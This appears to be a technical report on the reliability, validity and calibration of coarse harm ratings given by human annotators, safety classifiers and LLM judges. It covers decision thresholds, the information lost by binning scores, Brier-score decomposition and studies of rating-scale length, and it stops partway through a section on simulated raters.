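# Reliability and validity of coarse harm ratings by annotators and AI models

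## What a coarse harm rating is and what it is for

A harm rating is a label or number that indicates how likely a piece of content is to be harmful, or how bad the harm would be. Online platforms and AI developers attach such ratings to users' posts, prompts sent to language models, and the models' replies. Many of these ratings are coarse, meaning they use a few ordered levels, such as negligible, low, medium and high. The rater sometimes picks the level directly, or a program computes a fine-grained score and reports only the level whose range contains it, a step called binning.

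The rater may be a human annotator, a safety classifier (a model trained to detect harmful prompts or responses, also called a guard model) or an LLM judge (a large language model prompted to rate text).

### One message, four decisions

Someone might post "Show up tomorrow and you'll leave in an ambulance" in a sports club's group chat. The message may be a threat, or ordinary talk before a hard training session. An annotator might give it 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, a safety classifier might give it 0.46 for threatening harassment, and an LLM judge might give it severity 3 out of 5.

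The classifier's score determines what happens to the message immediately. An operator that blocks everything above 0.8 lets it through, but if the same operator also sends everything above 0.4 to a moderator, a person reads it. OpenAI recommends roughly this approach in the guide to its moderation models, which return a yes/no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each harm category. Developers can start from the flag and use the scores for routing, audit trails and human-review queues, but OpenAI warns against blocking messages automatically based on a score.

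A benchmark is more likely to use the LLM judge's 3. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a safety benchmark for chatbots acting as counsellors, has an LLM rate harm from 1 to 5. When comparing the LLM with clinical experts, it counts every rating of 2 or more as "harmful", so the ambulance message would get the same label as a message rated 5.

An annotator's harm rating may become training data. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, note that developers increasingly collect ordered ratings for this purpose because a safe/unsafe label is too crude. How much information the ratings retain depends on how they are converted into training labels. *TIDE* (2023), a project on bias in toxicity classifiers, converted both "toxic" and "very toxic" to 1.0 and "not toxic" to 0.0, and discarded the "not sure" answers. A model trained on those numbers cannot learn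 which toxic comments the annotators found worse.

A rating good enough to sort a review queue may be useless as a training target, and the reverse can also be true.

### Probability, severity and confidence

A harm rating of "high" can refer to any of three quantities. Harm probability is the chance that the item belongs to a harm category. Harm severity is how bad the harm would be if the item is harmful. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI risk, likewise defines severity as the magnitude or intensity of negative impacts. Confidence is how sure the rater is of the label, which depends on how much evidence the rater has.

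Probability, severity and confidence can vary separately, as they do in the club chat. The members joke like this every week, so the probability that the ambulance message is a real threat is perhaps 5%. Its severity is high, because if the threat is real, someone ends up in hospital. A moderator who has read months of the chat can be highly confident in the 5% estimate, while one who sees only that line might also guess 5% but have almost no confidence in it. A message that calls another member an idiot is almost certainly an insult, but barely serious. It would rank above the ambulance message in a queue sorted by probability and below it in one sorted by severity.

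Google's *Safety settings*, the guide to the content filters of its Gemini models, also distinguishes the probability that content is unsafe from its severity. In its example, "The robot punched me" might have a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although a reader may find the second sentence more severe. Google's levels, from negligible to high, express only probability.

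The term "confidence" causes more trouble, partly because it has a second use. OpenAI describes its category scores as the model's "confidence" that the input contains a kind of content, which makes them statements about harm probability in this report's terms. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) separates the two ideas by giving each its own vocabulary for use in the United Nations climate assessments. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and reflects the evidence and how far it agrees. Likelihood terms stand for probability ranges, such as 66 to 100% for "likely" and 0 to 33% for "unlikely". Writers may not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. The note also cites evidence that readers interpret a likelihood term differently when the consequences look grave, so severity can affect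 how they read a probability label even if the rater kept the two separate.

Harm datasets often break these rules. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) coded comments as −2 for very toxic, −1 for toxic, 0 for unsure and 1 for not toxic. An annotator who was unsure whether a comment was a slur or a quotation of one therefore rated it one step milder than "toxic".

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models from the Qwen team that sort text into "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe". The team calls these severity levels, yet it defines "controversial" as content whose harmfulness depends on context or is open to disagreement. It also used disagreement between models to assign the label. It split its training data in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples. It then ran each pair on the other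 half and marked an item as controversial where the two predictions conflicted. A message about a very grave harm can therefore be rated "controversial" because it is unclear whether the message is harmful.

A cleaner design records uncertainty in a separate field. The guidelines in *Adverse Event Extraction from Discharge Summaries* (2025), a medical annotation project, tell annotators to choose the label they think is right and to add a "low confidence" mark when they are unsure.

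### What arithmetic the levels allow

Even if a scale measures only severity, there is a limit to what one can do with its numbers. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales into four types by which changes to the numbers leave their meaning intact.

| Scale | What the numbers convey | Changes that keep the meaning | Harm example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any one-to-one renaming | Harassment, fraud, self-harm |
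| Ordinal | Also more or less | Any change that keeps the order | Low, medium, high severity |
| Interval | Also equal differences | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Severity on a scale with steps shown to be equal |
| Ratio | Also equal ratios, with a true zero | Multiplying by a positive constant | Number of people injured |

Coarse harm levels are ordinal, so coding low, medium and high as 1, 2 and 3 is a convention, and 1, 2 and 10 would keep the same order. The choice of numbers affects averages. Suppose chatbot A gives two replies of medium severity, and chatbot B gives one low and one high. Both average 2 if the levels are coded 1, 2 and 3. B looks worse if they are coded 1, 2 and 10, with an average of 5.5 against 2, but A looks worse if they are coded 1, 9 and 10, with an average of 9 against 5.5. Averaging therefore requires the extra assumption that the distances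 between the numbers match the distances in harm.

Stevens conceded that psychologists averaged ordinal data all the time and often got fruitful results. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) go further in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, arguing that choosing statistics by scale type does not work in practice, because whether a calculation makes sense depends on the question. They retell a parable by the psychometrician Frederic Lord, in which a statistician averages the numbers on football jerseys. The numbers only identify players, but averaging them is a sensible way to test a complaint that the freshmen received unusually low ones.

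A lower average rating can show that annotators gave lower numbers this month, but it shows that the chatbot did less harm only if the spacing of the numbers roughly matches the differences in harm between levels. According to *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), leaderboards that treat ordered scores as evenly spaced can get the direction of an effect wrong, and more data will not fix the error. Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, add that an analyst who uses only averages cannot be sure of detecting such errors. They recommend ordered-probit models, which treat the levels as ranges of an unobserved continuous quantity and estimate the boundaries between them.

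Multiplying levels demands more, since a 4 must then stand for twice the harm of a 2. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, a benchmark of dangerous scientific questions, score a model's response as

S = H × R × (E + N) / 8

where H is the severity level of the question (1 to 5), R is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it answers, and E and N are ratings from 1 to 4 for how executable the answer is and how much new risk it adds. A feeble answer to a level-5 question (E = N = 1) scores 1.25. A fairly useful answer to a level-2 question (E = N = 3) scores 1.5 and so counts as worse. Recode the five severity levels as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which keeps their order, and the scores become 4 and 1.5. The ranking has flipped, and nothing in the levels themselves says which coding is correct.

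Similar formulas appear in company policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an AI provider that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability to get a risk score between 1 and 64, and criticizes the provider for not explaining where the component scores come from.

Risk analysts have studied the problem longest in risk matrices, tables that turn a frequency level and a severity level into a priority. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than chance. Online content plausibly has that pattern, with many insults and few credible threats.

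### Reliability, validity, calibration and thresholds

Five further terms describe how good a rating is and how people act on it.

- Reliability is how far ratings repeat across raters, occasions or wordings. An LLM judge that calls the ambulance message "medium" on Monday and "high" on Tuesday is unreliable on that message.
- Validity is how far a rating measures the harm its name refers to. A severity score that climbs with every swear word and stays low for polite blackmail has poor validity.
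- Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated classifier gives 0.7 to a thousand messages, about 700 of them are harassment.
- A cut point is the score at which one level ends and the next begins. With a cut point at 0.40, a message that scores 0.39 is "low" and one that scores 0.41 is "medium".
- A decision threshold is the score above which someone takes an action. A children's site may block at 0.3 and a crime-fiction forum at 0.9, with the same classifier.

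Calibration in this sense applies to harm probability but not to severity, because a severity level of "high" has no frequency to match.

The choice of threshold can change how well a classifier appears to perform. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which treats "controversial" as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats it as safe. On prompts from the ToxicChat benchmark, the largest version has an F1 score of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. F1 is a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed harms and false alarms. On the Aegis benchmark, strict mode scores higher, at 91.4 compared with 76.0 for loose mode. The model and its levels are the same in both tests, but the benchmarks differ in what they count as unsafe.

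A rating can be reliable and still invalid, because raters can share a mistake. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compared nine LLMs with human annotators on ten questions about online comments. The LLMs agreed with one another more on whether a comment was hate speech than on almost any other question (0.861 on an agreement coefficient where 1 is perfect), but their agreement with the median human answer was the lowest of the ten, at 0.700. The two figures come from different coefficients, so their ranks among the ten questions are more informative than the gap between them. *StereoTales* (2026), which had LLMs and people rate how harmful various stereotypes are, also found the LLMs more consistent with one another than the people were. But models from Google's Gemini and Gemma families rated harm below the human average on nearly every attribute, in places by about a full point on a five-point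 scale, and asking them again would reproduce the same bias.

Unreliability, for its part, puts a ceiling on validity. Treat a rating as a stable part plus random error, and let its reliability be the share of its variance that comes from the stable part. The random error correlates with nothing, so

correlation(rating, harm) = correlation(stable part, harm) × √reliability

and the correlation with harm cannot exceed √reliability. A rating with a reliability of 0.64 can correlate with actual harm at 0.8 at best. (The formula assumes evenly spaced numbers, so for coarse levels it is a guide.) Noise in the human reference does the same damage. If a judge has a reliability of 0.9 and the human labels 0.5, the two cannot correlate above √(0.9 × 0.5), about 0.67, even if both track exactly the same thing.

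That is why *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of LLM judges, asks evaluators to publish the reliability of the human ratings they compare against. Occasionally those ratings are very reliable. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators correlated with one another at 0.967 on average, so noise in their ratings could hardly explain any large disagreement with the LLM judges. Harm is usually harder to rate consistently. Li and colleagues had three experts with doctoral-level training give scientific answers a single harm rating from 1 to 5, and their agreement was only 0.568. When the same experts rated executability and new risk separately, agreement rose to 0.811 for executability and 0.768 for new risk. Li and colleagues conclude that each expert had been privately weighing the two in their own way. The separate scales had four levels instead of five,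 which may account for a little of the gain.

### What the evidence must answer

In Mishra and colleagues' account, an item has a true severity that nobody can observe directly. Each rater perceives that severity in their own way and then chooses a severity level based on that perception. Information can be lost or change its meaning at each step.

Binning a harm score discards detail, which matters if the finer score would have led to a different decision. The loss may not matter for a yes/no block, but it may matter a great deal for a review queue with room for only fifty messages a day.

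Two raters can see the same harm and report different levels because people use scales differently. Mishra and colleagues point out that some people use only the ends of a scale, while others cluster around a favourite number.

The levels of a harm scale can differ in the type of harm as well as the amount. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) acknowledges that this is true of the four severity levels in its experiment. The lower levels mostly described losses of accuracy or quality, while the high level introduced systematic bias against a protected group. A model that reacts more strongly to "high" in that experiment may be responding to the greater harm or to the discrimination.

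## What binning discards and when a decision loses by it

An operator who must either block or allow a message can err by blocking a harmless one, with loss c_FP (FP for false positive), or by allowing a harmful one, with loss c_FN (FN for false negative). These two losses determine the best decision threshold. Whether binning makes the decision worse depends on where that threshold falls among the cut points.

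### From two costs to one threshold

Let p be the calibrated probability that a message is harmful. Blocking is a mistake only if the message is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Allowing is a mistake only if the message is harmful, so its expected cost is p × c_FN. Blocking is cheaper when

(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN

and solving for p gives the threshold

t = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

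If a missed harm is nine times as bad as a wrongful block, t is 0.1, so the operator should block many messages that are probably harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general formula that allows for losses from correct decisions too. It also notes that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

Costs can include wasted time or the severity of an illness, as in Elkan's examples, and in a moderation system c_FN reflects the severity of the harm. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20 and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20. Approving a payment of x dollars loses x if it is fraudulent and earns 2% of x if it is legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 payment only if the probability of fraud exceeds 40%, but a $1,000 payment if it exceeds about 4%. A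 moderator likewise needs a much lower threshold for a threat of serious violence than for an insult, so even a single operator rarely has just one threshold.

### A threshold inside a level

Suppose a service reports LOW for every probability from 0 to 0.2, and 1,000 items fall in that level, with their probabilities spread evenly across it. Their average probability is 0.1, so about 100 are harmful. If a missed harm is a loss of 9 and a wrongful block is a loss of 1, the blocking threshold t is 0.1, in the middle of the level.

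An operator who sees the probabilities allows the 500 items below 0.1 and blocks the 500 above. The allowed items have an average probability of 0.05, so about 25 are harmful, for a loss of 225. The blocked items have an average probability of 0.15, so about 425 are harmless, for a loss of 425. The total loss is 650.

An operator who sees only the word LOW has no reason to treat one item differently from another. Allowing everything misses 100 harms, while blocking everything stops 900 harmless messages. Either choice gives a loss of 900, which is 250 more than without binning.

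A cut point at 0.1 would have avoided the whole loss, because every item in a level would then call for the same action. A cut point slightly off the threshold does little damage. The extra cost of choosing the wrong action for an item is

(c_FP + c_FN) × |p − t|

which comes to 0.1 for an item at 0.11 and to 1 for an item at 0.2. The expensive mistakes are the items far from the threshold that share a level with items on the other side of it.

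Other operators using the same service may assign different losses to errors. In the table, the 1,000 LOW items and the loss of 1 for a wrongful block stay the same, and only the loss for a missed harm changes.

| Cost of a missed harm | Threshold | Best single action for LOW | Cost with the level | Cost with the scores | Loss from binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.01 | Block all | 900 | 875 | 25 |
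| 19 | 0.05 | Block all | 900 | 775 | 125 |
| 9 | 0.10 | Either | 900 | 650 | 250 |
| 6 | 0.14 | Allow all | 600 | 543 | 57 |
| 4 | 0.20 | Allow all | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | Allow all | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The last two operators lose nothing by using the LOW label. Splitting the level at 0.1 eliminates the loss for the operator in the third row, but the one with a threshold of 0.05 still loses 125. To serve five different thresholds without loss, a service needs five cut points and so six levels. A provider that does not know its customers' costs cannot place those cut points, but it can give customers the score.

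Adding human review has the same effect within a single organisation. Suppose a moderator always judges correctly and costs 0.5 per item. The operator with costs of 9 and 1 then needs two thresholds: it should allow items below about 0.056, send those from there up to 0.5 for review, and block the rest. Reviewing every LOW item costs 500, while applying these thresholds to the scores costs about 431. If the moderator has time for only fifty items, the fifty with the highest scores contain about ten harmful ones, while fifty LOW items picked at random contain about five.

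Cut points can also go out of date. Elkan proves a formula for correcting probabilities when the share of positive cases changes but the harmful and harmless cases each look the same as before. Suppose a classifier's scores were calibrated when 1% of messages were harassment, and a coordinated campaign raises the share to 5%. A message that scored 0.1 now has a probability of about 0.37, and a score of about 0.02 now corresponds to a probability of 0.1. An operator that has the scores can lower its threshold from 0.1 to 0.02, but one that has only levels, the lowest covering all scores below 0.1, can't separate the messages in that level that score above 0.02 from the rest.

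### Why levels cannot beat the scores they come from

The operator with levels did no better than the operator with scores in any of these cases, and this holds in general. A level is a function of the score, so anyone who has the score can work out the level and copy any level-based policy. The best score-based policy therefore does at least as well as the best level-based policy, for any loss function and any set of actions.

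David Blackwell generalized this argument in the early 1950s in his work on comparing experiments. He showed that one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision-maker if and only if someone with only the first could reproduce the second, adding random noise if necessary. Binning meets this condition in only one direction, since anyone can turn a number into its bin but nobody can recover 0.03 or 0.17 from the label LOW.

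A similar result holds for proper scores, which grade probability forecasts so that a forecaster expects to do best by stating an honest probability. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) formalises what it means for one forecast to be better informed than another, and shows that the better-informed forecast does better on the part of the score that rewards telling cases apart.

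Blackwell's result assumes that the decision-maker uses the original score well, which requires knowing what the score means. A raw classifier output of 0.1 need not mean a 10% chance of harm. Elkan notes that naive Bayesian classifiers, a simple family of statistical models, tend to rank cases correctly but usually give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Elkan's remedy is to find the threshold by trial on real data. An operator who instead applies t = 0.1 to the raw output could do worse than one who has only four levels but knows how often cases at each level are harmful.

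### How much variance a few levels keep

A provider with many unknown customers may want a general measure of what a grouping loses. Cox (1957), in *Note on Grouping*, asked how to condense observations into a few groups while keeping as much information as possible. (This is the statistician D. R. Cox, and not the Cox who criticised risk matrices.) The usual measure replaces each score by the average of its level and asks how much of the original variance remains:

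share kept = variance of the level averages / variance of the original scores

The rest is the variance within levels. *Optimal Grouping, Spacing, Stratification and Piecewise Constant Approximation* (Eubank, 1982) shows that Cox's "loss of information" amounts to this variance.

When a normally distributed score is cut in the middle, the upper half averages 0.798 standard deviations above the mean and the lower half 0.798 below it. The variance of those two values is 0.798², or 0.637, so two levels keep 64% of the score's variance. Three or more levels need numerical methods. In *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*, Max (1960) computed the best cut points for engineers who had to send a continuous signal as a small set of digital values. The table compares these results with a cruder rule examined in *Optimal binning of continuous traits* (Wu, Rosa and colleagues, 2026), a study of how dairy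 breeders turn measurements of cattle into scores. That rule fixes the outer cut points at three standard deviations from the mean and divides the space between them equally.

| Levels | Variance kept with the best cut points | Variance kept with outer cut points at ±3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | Not applicable |
| 3 | 81% | 3% |
| 4 | 88% | 65% |
| 5 | 92% | 75% |
| 6 | 94% | 84% |

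The first column is encouraging for coarse ratings. Going from two levels to four recovers most of what a yes/no label loses, and each further level adds less. Max found that with many levels, doubling their number cuts the remaining error to about a quarter. According to Wu and colleagues, it takes seven levels to keep 95% and twenty to keep 99%. The levels don't need ideal spacing either. Four levels still keep 88% if the inner levels have equal widths and only the outer cut points are set to their best positions.

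But in the second column, the cut points are in the wrong place. With three levels, nearly every score falls in the middle one, so the rating provides almost no information. Four levels cut this way do barely better than a single cut at the mean, because the two outer levels are almost empty.

Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, works out what researchers lose when they split a continuous variable in two. If the original score has a correlation of r with some other normally distributed quantity, a score cut at the mean has a correlation of only 0.798r. Away from the mean the loss grows. A cut half a standard deviation above it keeps 58% of the variance that the score explained, a cut at one standard deviation keeps 44%, and a cut at one and a half keeps 27%. Cohen's general formula for the multiplier on r is

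e = h / √(q × (1 − q))

where q is the share of items above the cut and h is the height of the normal curve there. A "harmful" label that applies to the top 1% of items would keep only about 7% of the explained variance.

Binning wastes data. Cohen calculates that with a true correlation of 0.30 and a sample of 80 cases, a conventional significance test on the full scores has a 78% chance of detecting the correlation. Splitting one variable at the mean lowers the chance to 57%, the same as using full scores from only 50 cases. Splitting both variables lowers it to 39%, the equivalent of 32 cases. An evaluator who compares a judge's yes/no verdicts with annotators' yes/no verdicts is splitting both variables.

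These percentages assume normal distributions, which harm scores seldom have. Most content is harmless, so the scores cluster near zero with a long tail to the right. Suppose that scores follow an exponential distribution with an average of 0.05, and that a service cuts the scale at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. More than 99% of items fall in the lowest level, and the four levels together keep about 17% of the variance. Cut points chosen for that distribution would keep about 89%, much the same as for a normal score. Skew is therefore a problem mainly when a service spaces its levels evenly along the scale without considering where the scores fall. Cohen allows one exception to the general warning. When skew is extreme and the relationship is step-shaped, a split variable can correlate better than the original, although a method that models the step directly will do better still.

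Variance kept is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. The cut that keeps 7% of the variance separates exactly the cases an operator needs to separate if their threshold is at that cut, whereas a grouping that keeps 88% can still combine cases from both sides of a threshold that falls in the middle of a level.

### What binning does to the Brier score

Variance kept is a property of the scores alone and does not check them against what happened. The Brier score does. If f is the stated probability for an item and o is 1 when the item is harmful and 0 when it is not, the Brier score is the average of (f − o)² over all items. Lower is better. Forecasters usually split it into three components:

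Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability here is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so lower is better and a perfectly calibrated classifier scores 0. It does not measure whether raters agree. Resolution measures how much the observed frequency varies from one stated probability to another, and it is higher for a classifier that separates risky items from safe ones. Uncertainty is b × (1 − b), where b is the overall share of harmful items, so it does not depend on the classifier.

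For the 1,000 LOW items, b is 0.1 and uncertainty is 0.09. The original calibrated scores have a reliability of 0 and a resolution equal to their variance, 0.0033, so their Brier score is 0.0867. When the service replaces every score with the level's average of 0.1, the scores remain perfectly calibrated, because 10% of the items are harmful, and reliability stays at 0. But the scores no longer distinguish between these items, so resolution falls to 0 and the Brier score rises to 0.09.

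Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, show where the missing 0.0033 goes. The three-part formula is exact only if the analyst groups items by each distinct stated probability. Analysts often sort probabilities into bins first, and two more terms then appear:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + within-bin variance − within-bin covariance

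Within-bin variance is the average squared difference between the scores and their bin's average. Within-bin covariance is twice the average product of each score's difference from its bin's average score and the item's difference from the bin's average outcome, so it is large when the higher scores in a bin belong to the more harmful items. In the LOW level, the variance is 0.0033 and the covariance is 0.0067, so the full score is 0.09 + 0.0033 − 0.0067, or 0.0867 after rounding. Replacing scores with bin averages sets both terms to zero, so the loss of skill from binning is the covariance minus the variance.

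The loss can be large in real forecasts. Stephenson and colleagues studied seven climate models' forecasts of whether the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal, with 4,928 cases in all. Before binning, the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19, while a constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. With only a few equal-width bins, the three-part sum was up to 25% higher than the true score. The two extra terms remained substantial at five bins or fewer, and harm scales usually have five levels or fewer.

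Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, add that the standard estimates of the score's components are biased, so small differences in reliability or resolution between two classifiers deserve caution.

A small change in the Brier score can hide a large increase in one operator's losses. Binning the LOW items raised the score by about 4% but raised losses for the operator with a threshold of 0.1 by 38%. The figures differ because the Brier score in effect averages losses over every threshold from 0 to 1, and binning LOW changes no decision for the four-fifths of thresholds above 0.2.

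### When the lost detail is noise

Stephenson and colleagues' formula also shows when binning helps. If scores within a level differ only at random, the within-bin covariance is zero but the within-bin variance is not, so replacing the scores with their average improves the Brier score. More generally, if each score in a level is the true probability plus independent noise, binning improves the Brier score whenever the noise varies more than the true probabilities do. The scores of an LLM judge that gives the same message 41 out of 100 on one run and 48 on the next may well be that noisy.

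Blackwell's result still holds, because an operator who knows how noisy the scores are can do better than using either the raw scores or the levels alone by moving each score part of the way towards its level's average. However, estimating how far to move the scores takes labelled data. Binning also doesn't remove noise near a cut point, where a tiny change in the score can shift the rating by a full level.

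The stronger argument for bins is that they make it simple to check calibration, which the cost-based threshold requires. With only a few levels, calibration can be checked by labeling a sample from each level and counting the positive cases. Histogram binning does this by sorting scores into bins and reporting the observed share of positive cases in each bin as that bin's probability.

A continuous score is hard to check this way because almost no two items share exactly the same value. Analysts usually sort the scores into bins and compare the average score in each bin with the observed frequency. If the scores are too high for half the items in a bin and too low for the other half, the errors cancel. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove that for any choice of bins, there are cases in which the measured calibration error is zero and the true error is at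 least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also found a smaller discrepancy in practice. For an image classifier with recalibrated scores, 15 bins gave an estimated error of about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the error was at least twice as high.

Histogram binning needs enough labels to estimate the frequency at each level separately. Estimating a frequency near 10% with a standard error of 3 percentage points takes about 100 labelled items, so four levels need about 400 labels and a hundred levels need about 10,000. In the notation of Kumar and colleagues, the number of labels grows in proportion to B/ε², where B is the number of bins and ε is the target error. Fitting a smooth curve from raw scores to probabilities needs only about 1/ε² labels, because every label helps to fit the whole curve, but nobody can then measure the calibration error of the result.

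Their own method combines the two. It fits a curve first, sorts the fitted values into bins with equal numbers of items, and reports the average fitted value in each bin. The number of labels it needs grows roughly as 1/ε² + B. In a test with 1,000 labelled images and 100 bins per class, the method cut the calibration error by 35% compared with histogram binning. It depends on choosing a type of curve that can fit the data reasonably well.

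*Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) proves that histogram binning with any fixed, finite set of bins becomes calibrated as labels accumulate, whatever the distribution of the data. When labels are scarce, the guarantee is limited by the bin with the fewest. This is a practical problem for harm ratings because the HIGH level often has the fewest labels. If it holds twelve labelled items and nine are harmful, the estimated share of harmful items is 75%, with a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

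An analyst can avoid empty bins by giving each one the same number of items. As a precaution, the analyst might also use one set of labelled items to place the cut points and another to estimate the frequencies, but this wastes labels. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, show on credit default data that the waste is large enough to matter. They also prove that the calibration guarantee still holds when the analyst uses the same items for both steps, and use this result to recommend how many bins to choose.

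### Choosing the number and position of levels

Using more levels reduces the loss from a misplaced threshold, but the gain shrinks quickly and each level has fewer labels behind it. Suppose the costs of the two mistakes add up to 10 and the threshold falls in the middle of a level. The total loss on the 1,000 LOW items is 250 if LOW is a single level, about 63 if it is split into two and about 16 if it is split into four. Each doubling of the number of levels divides the worst loss by four and doubles the number of labels needed for a given precision in each level.

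With a fixed supply of labels, finer levels can lead to worse decisions. An operator with 400 labels can give four levels 100 each or sixteen levels 25 each. For a frequency near 10%, the standard error is 3 percentage points with 100 labels and 6 with 25. A level whose true frequency is 7% could then easily appear to be at 13%, and an operator with a threshold of 10% would mistakenly block the whole level.

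Choosing where to put the cut points also involves a trade-off. Equal-sized levels are the easiest to calibrate, but *Categorisation of continuous risk factors in epidemiological publications* notes that they are not the most efficient for normal data, where larger groups in the centre keep more information. For skewed harm scores, equal-sized levels can put every cut point far below the decision threshold. In the exponential example above, four equal-sized levels have cut points at about 0.01, 0.03 and 0.07. If an operator's threshold is 0.5, every item it might want to block falls in the same level as items that score 0.08.

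How coarse a rating should be depends on who will use it. If a single operator knows its decision thresholds, two or three levels with cut points at those thresholds lose nothing that affects its decisions, and a modest number of labels can check them. A provider with many customers has no single set of thresholds to use, so it does better to keep the fine score, calibrate it with as many levels as its labels support, and let each customer set its own thresholds.

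## Tests outside AI: rating-scale length and coarsened forecasts

The losses calculated so far come from binning an existing score. An annotator starts with only an impression of how bad a message is, and the number of options on the form can change how well the annotator reports it. Psychologists have disagreed about the best number since the 1920s. *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (Preston and Colman, 2000) reviews earlier recommendations that range from two options to more than twenty.

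Forecasting researchers have tested coarse levels by rounding hundreds of thousands of real probability estimates and measuring how much this reduced their accuracy. Neither this research nor the work on rating-scale length involved ratings of harmful content.

### Ratings of shops and restaurants

Preston and Colman asked 149 people, mostly undergraduates, to think of a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person first gave it an overall rating from 0 to 100, then rated five aspects of its service, such as promptness and cleanliness, on each of eleven scales. Ten scales had from 2 to 11 options, and one asked for any number from 0 to 100. Only the ends of each scale had labels, "very poor" and "very good". Everyone got the scales in a different random order, and 129 people repeated the questionnaire one to three weeks later.

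| Options | Retest correlation | Correlation with overall rating | Discriminating power | Ease of use | Lets me express my feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 19.2 | 79 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 16.8 | 81 | 40 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 18.6 | 82 | 52 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 20.8 | 84 | 64 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 21.5 | 81 | 63 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 20.8 | 82 | 69 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 22.2 | 82 | 69 |
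| 9 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 23.7 | 81 | 73 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 22.3 | 83 | 76 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 23.0 | 77 | 73 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 23.4 | 74 | 79 |

The retest correlation compares each person's answers on the two occasions. Preston and Colman tested validity by correlating the total of the five answers with the overall rating. Discriminating power is a t statistic for the gap between the third of respondents with the best overall opinion and the third with the worst, and a larger value means the scale separated the two groups more clearly. The last two columns show how respondents rated the scales themselves, out of 100.

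Scales with two, three or four options had the lowest reliability, validity and discriminating power, and most of the improvement from adding options came by about seven. The evidence is strongest for reliability. The two-point and three-point scales were significantly less reliable than every scale with six to ten options, and the 101-point scale was significantly less reliable than those with eight or nine. None of the differences in validity was statistically significant. For discriminating power, the only significant differences were between the three-point scale and the scales with 9 and 101 options, which did better.

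Respondents found the short scales quick to use but crude, and liked the ten-point scale best overall. Preston and Colman generally recommend seven, nine or ten options, but accept five or even three when people answer under time pressure.

The figures probably overstate the validity of short scales, because the validity test adds up five answers. Five two-point answers give a total with six possible values, which is no longer very coarse. The two-point total had a correlation about 7% lower than the 101-point total's, whereas splitting a single normally distributed score at its mean lowers its correlation by about 20%. Annotation with only one label per message doesn't get the benefit of adding up several answers.

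The validity test is also weak because it compares people's ratings with their own overall opinion, given in the same questionnaire. It shows that their answers are consistent, but nobody checked whether the service was actually prompt.

Surveys on other topics have given less consistent results. Maitland (2009), in *How Many Scale Points Should I Include for Attitudinal Questions?*, describes one review that favoured five to seven points, and an analysis of more than 300 repeated survey questions in which two-point scales were the most reliable and six-point and seven-point scales did relatively badly. People may find it easier to give the same answer twice about which side they are on than about how strongly they feel. In the same analysis, three-point scales were less reliable than those with two or four points. People who have an opinion but do not want to work it out can choose the middle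 option, so there is reason to be wary of asking annotators for low, medium or high.

### Simulated raters

Computer simulations let researchers vary the number of options while holding everything else fixed. Their results depend heavily on what "everything else" includes.

Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer (1985), in *The Effect of Number of Rating Scale Categories on Levels of Interrater Reliability*, simulated pairs of raters who each judged 200 cases. They fixed how often the two raters chose exactly the same category at 30, 50, 60 or 70%, whether the scale had 2 categories or 100. Agreement corrected for chance rose steeply up to seven categories and rose little after that. With 60% exact agreement, the corrected coefficient was 0.54 at seven categories and 0.59 at 100.

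Simple arithmetic explains most of this. If a is the share of exact agreement, k is the number of categories, and disagreements fall evenly over the remaining combinations, then

coefficient = 1 − (1 − a) × k / (k − 1)

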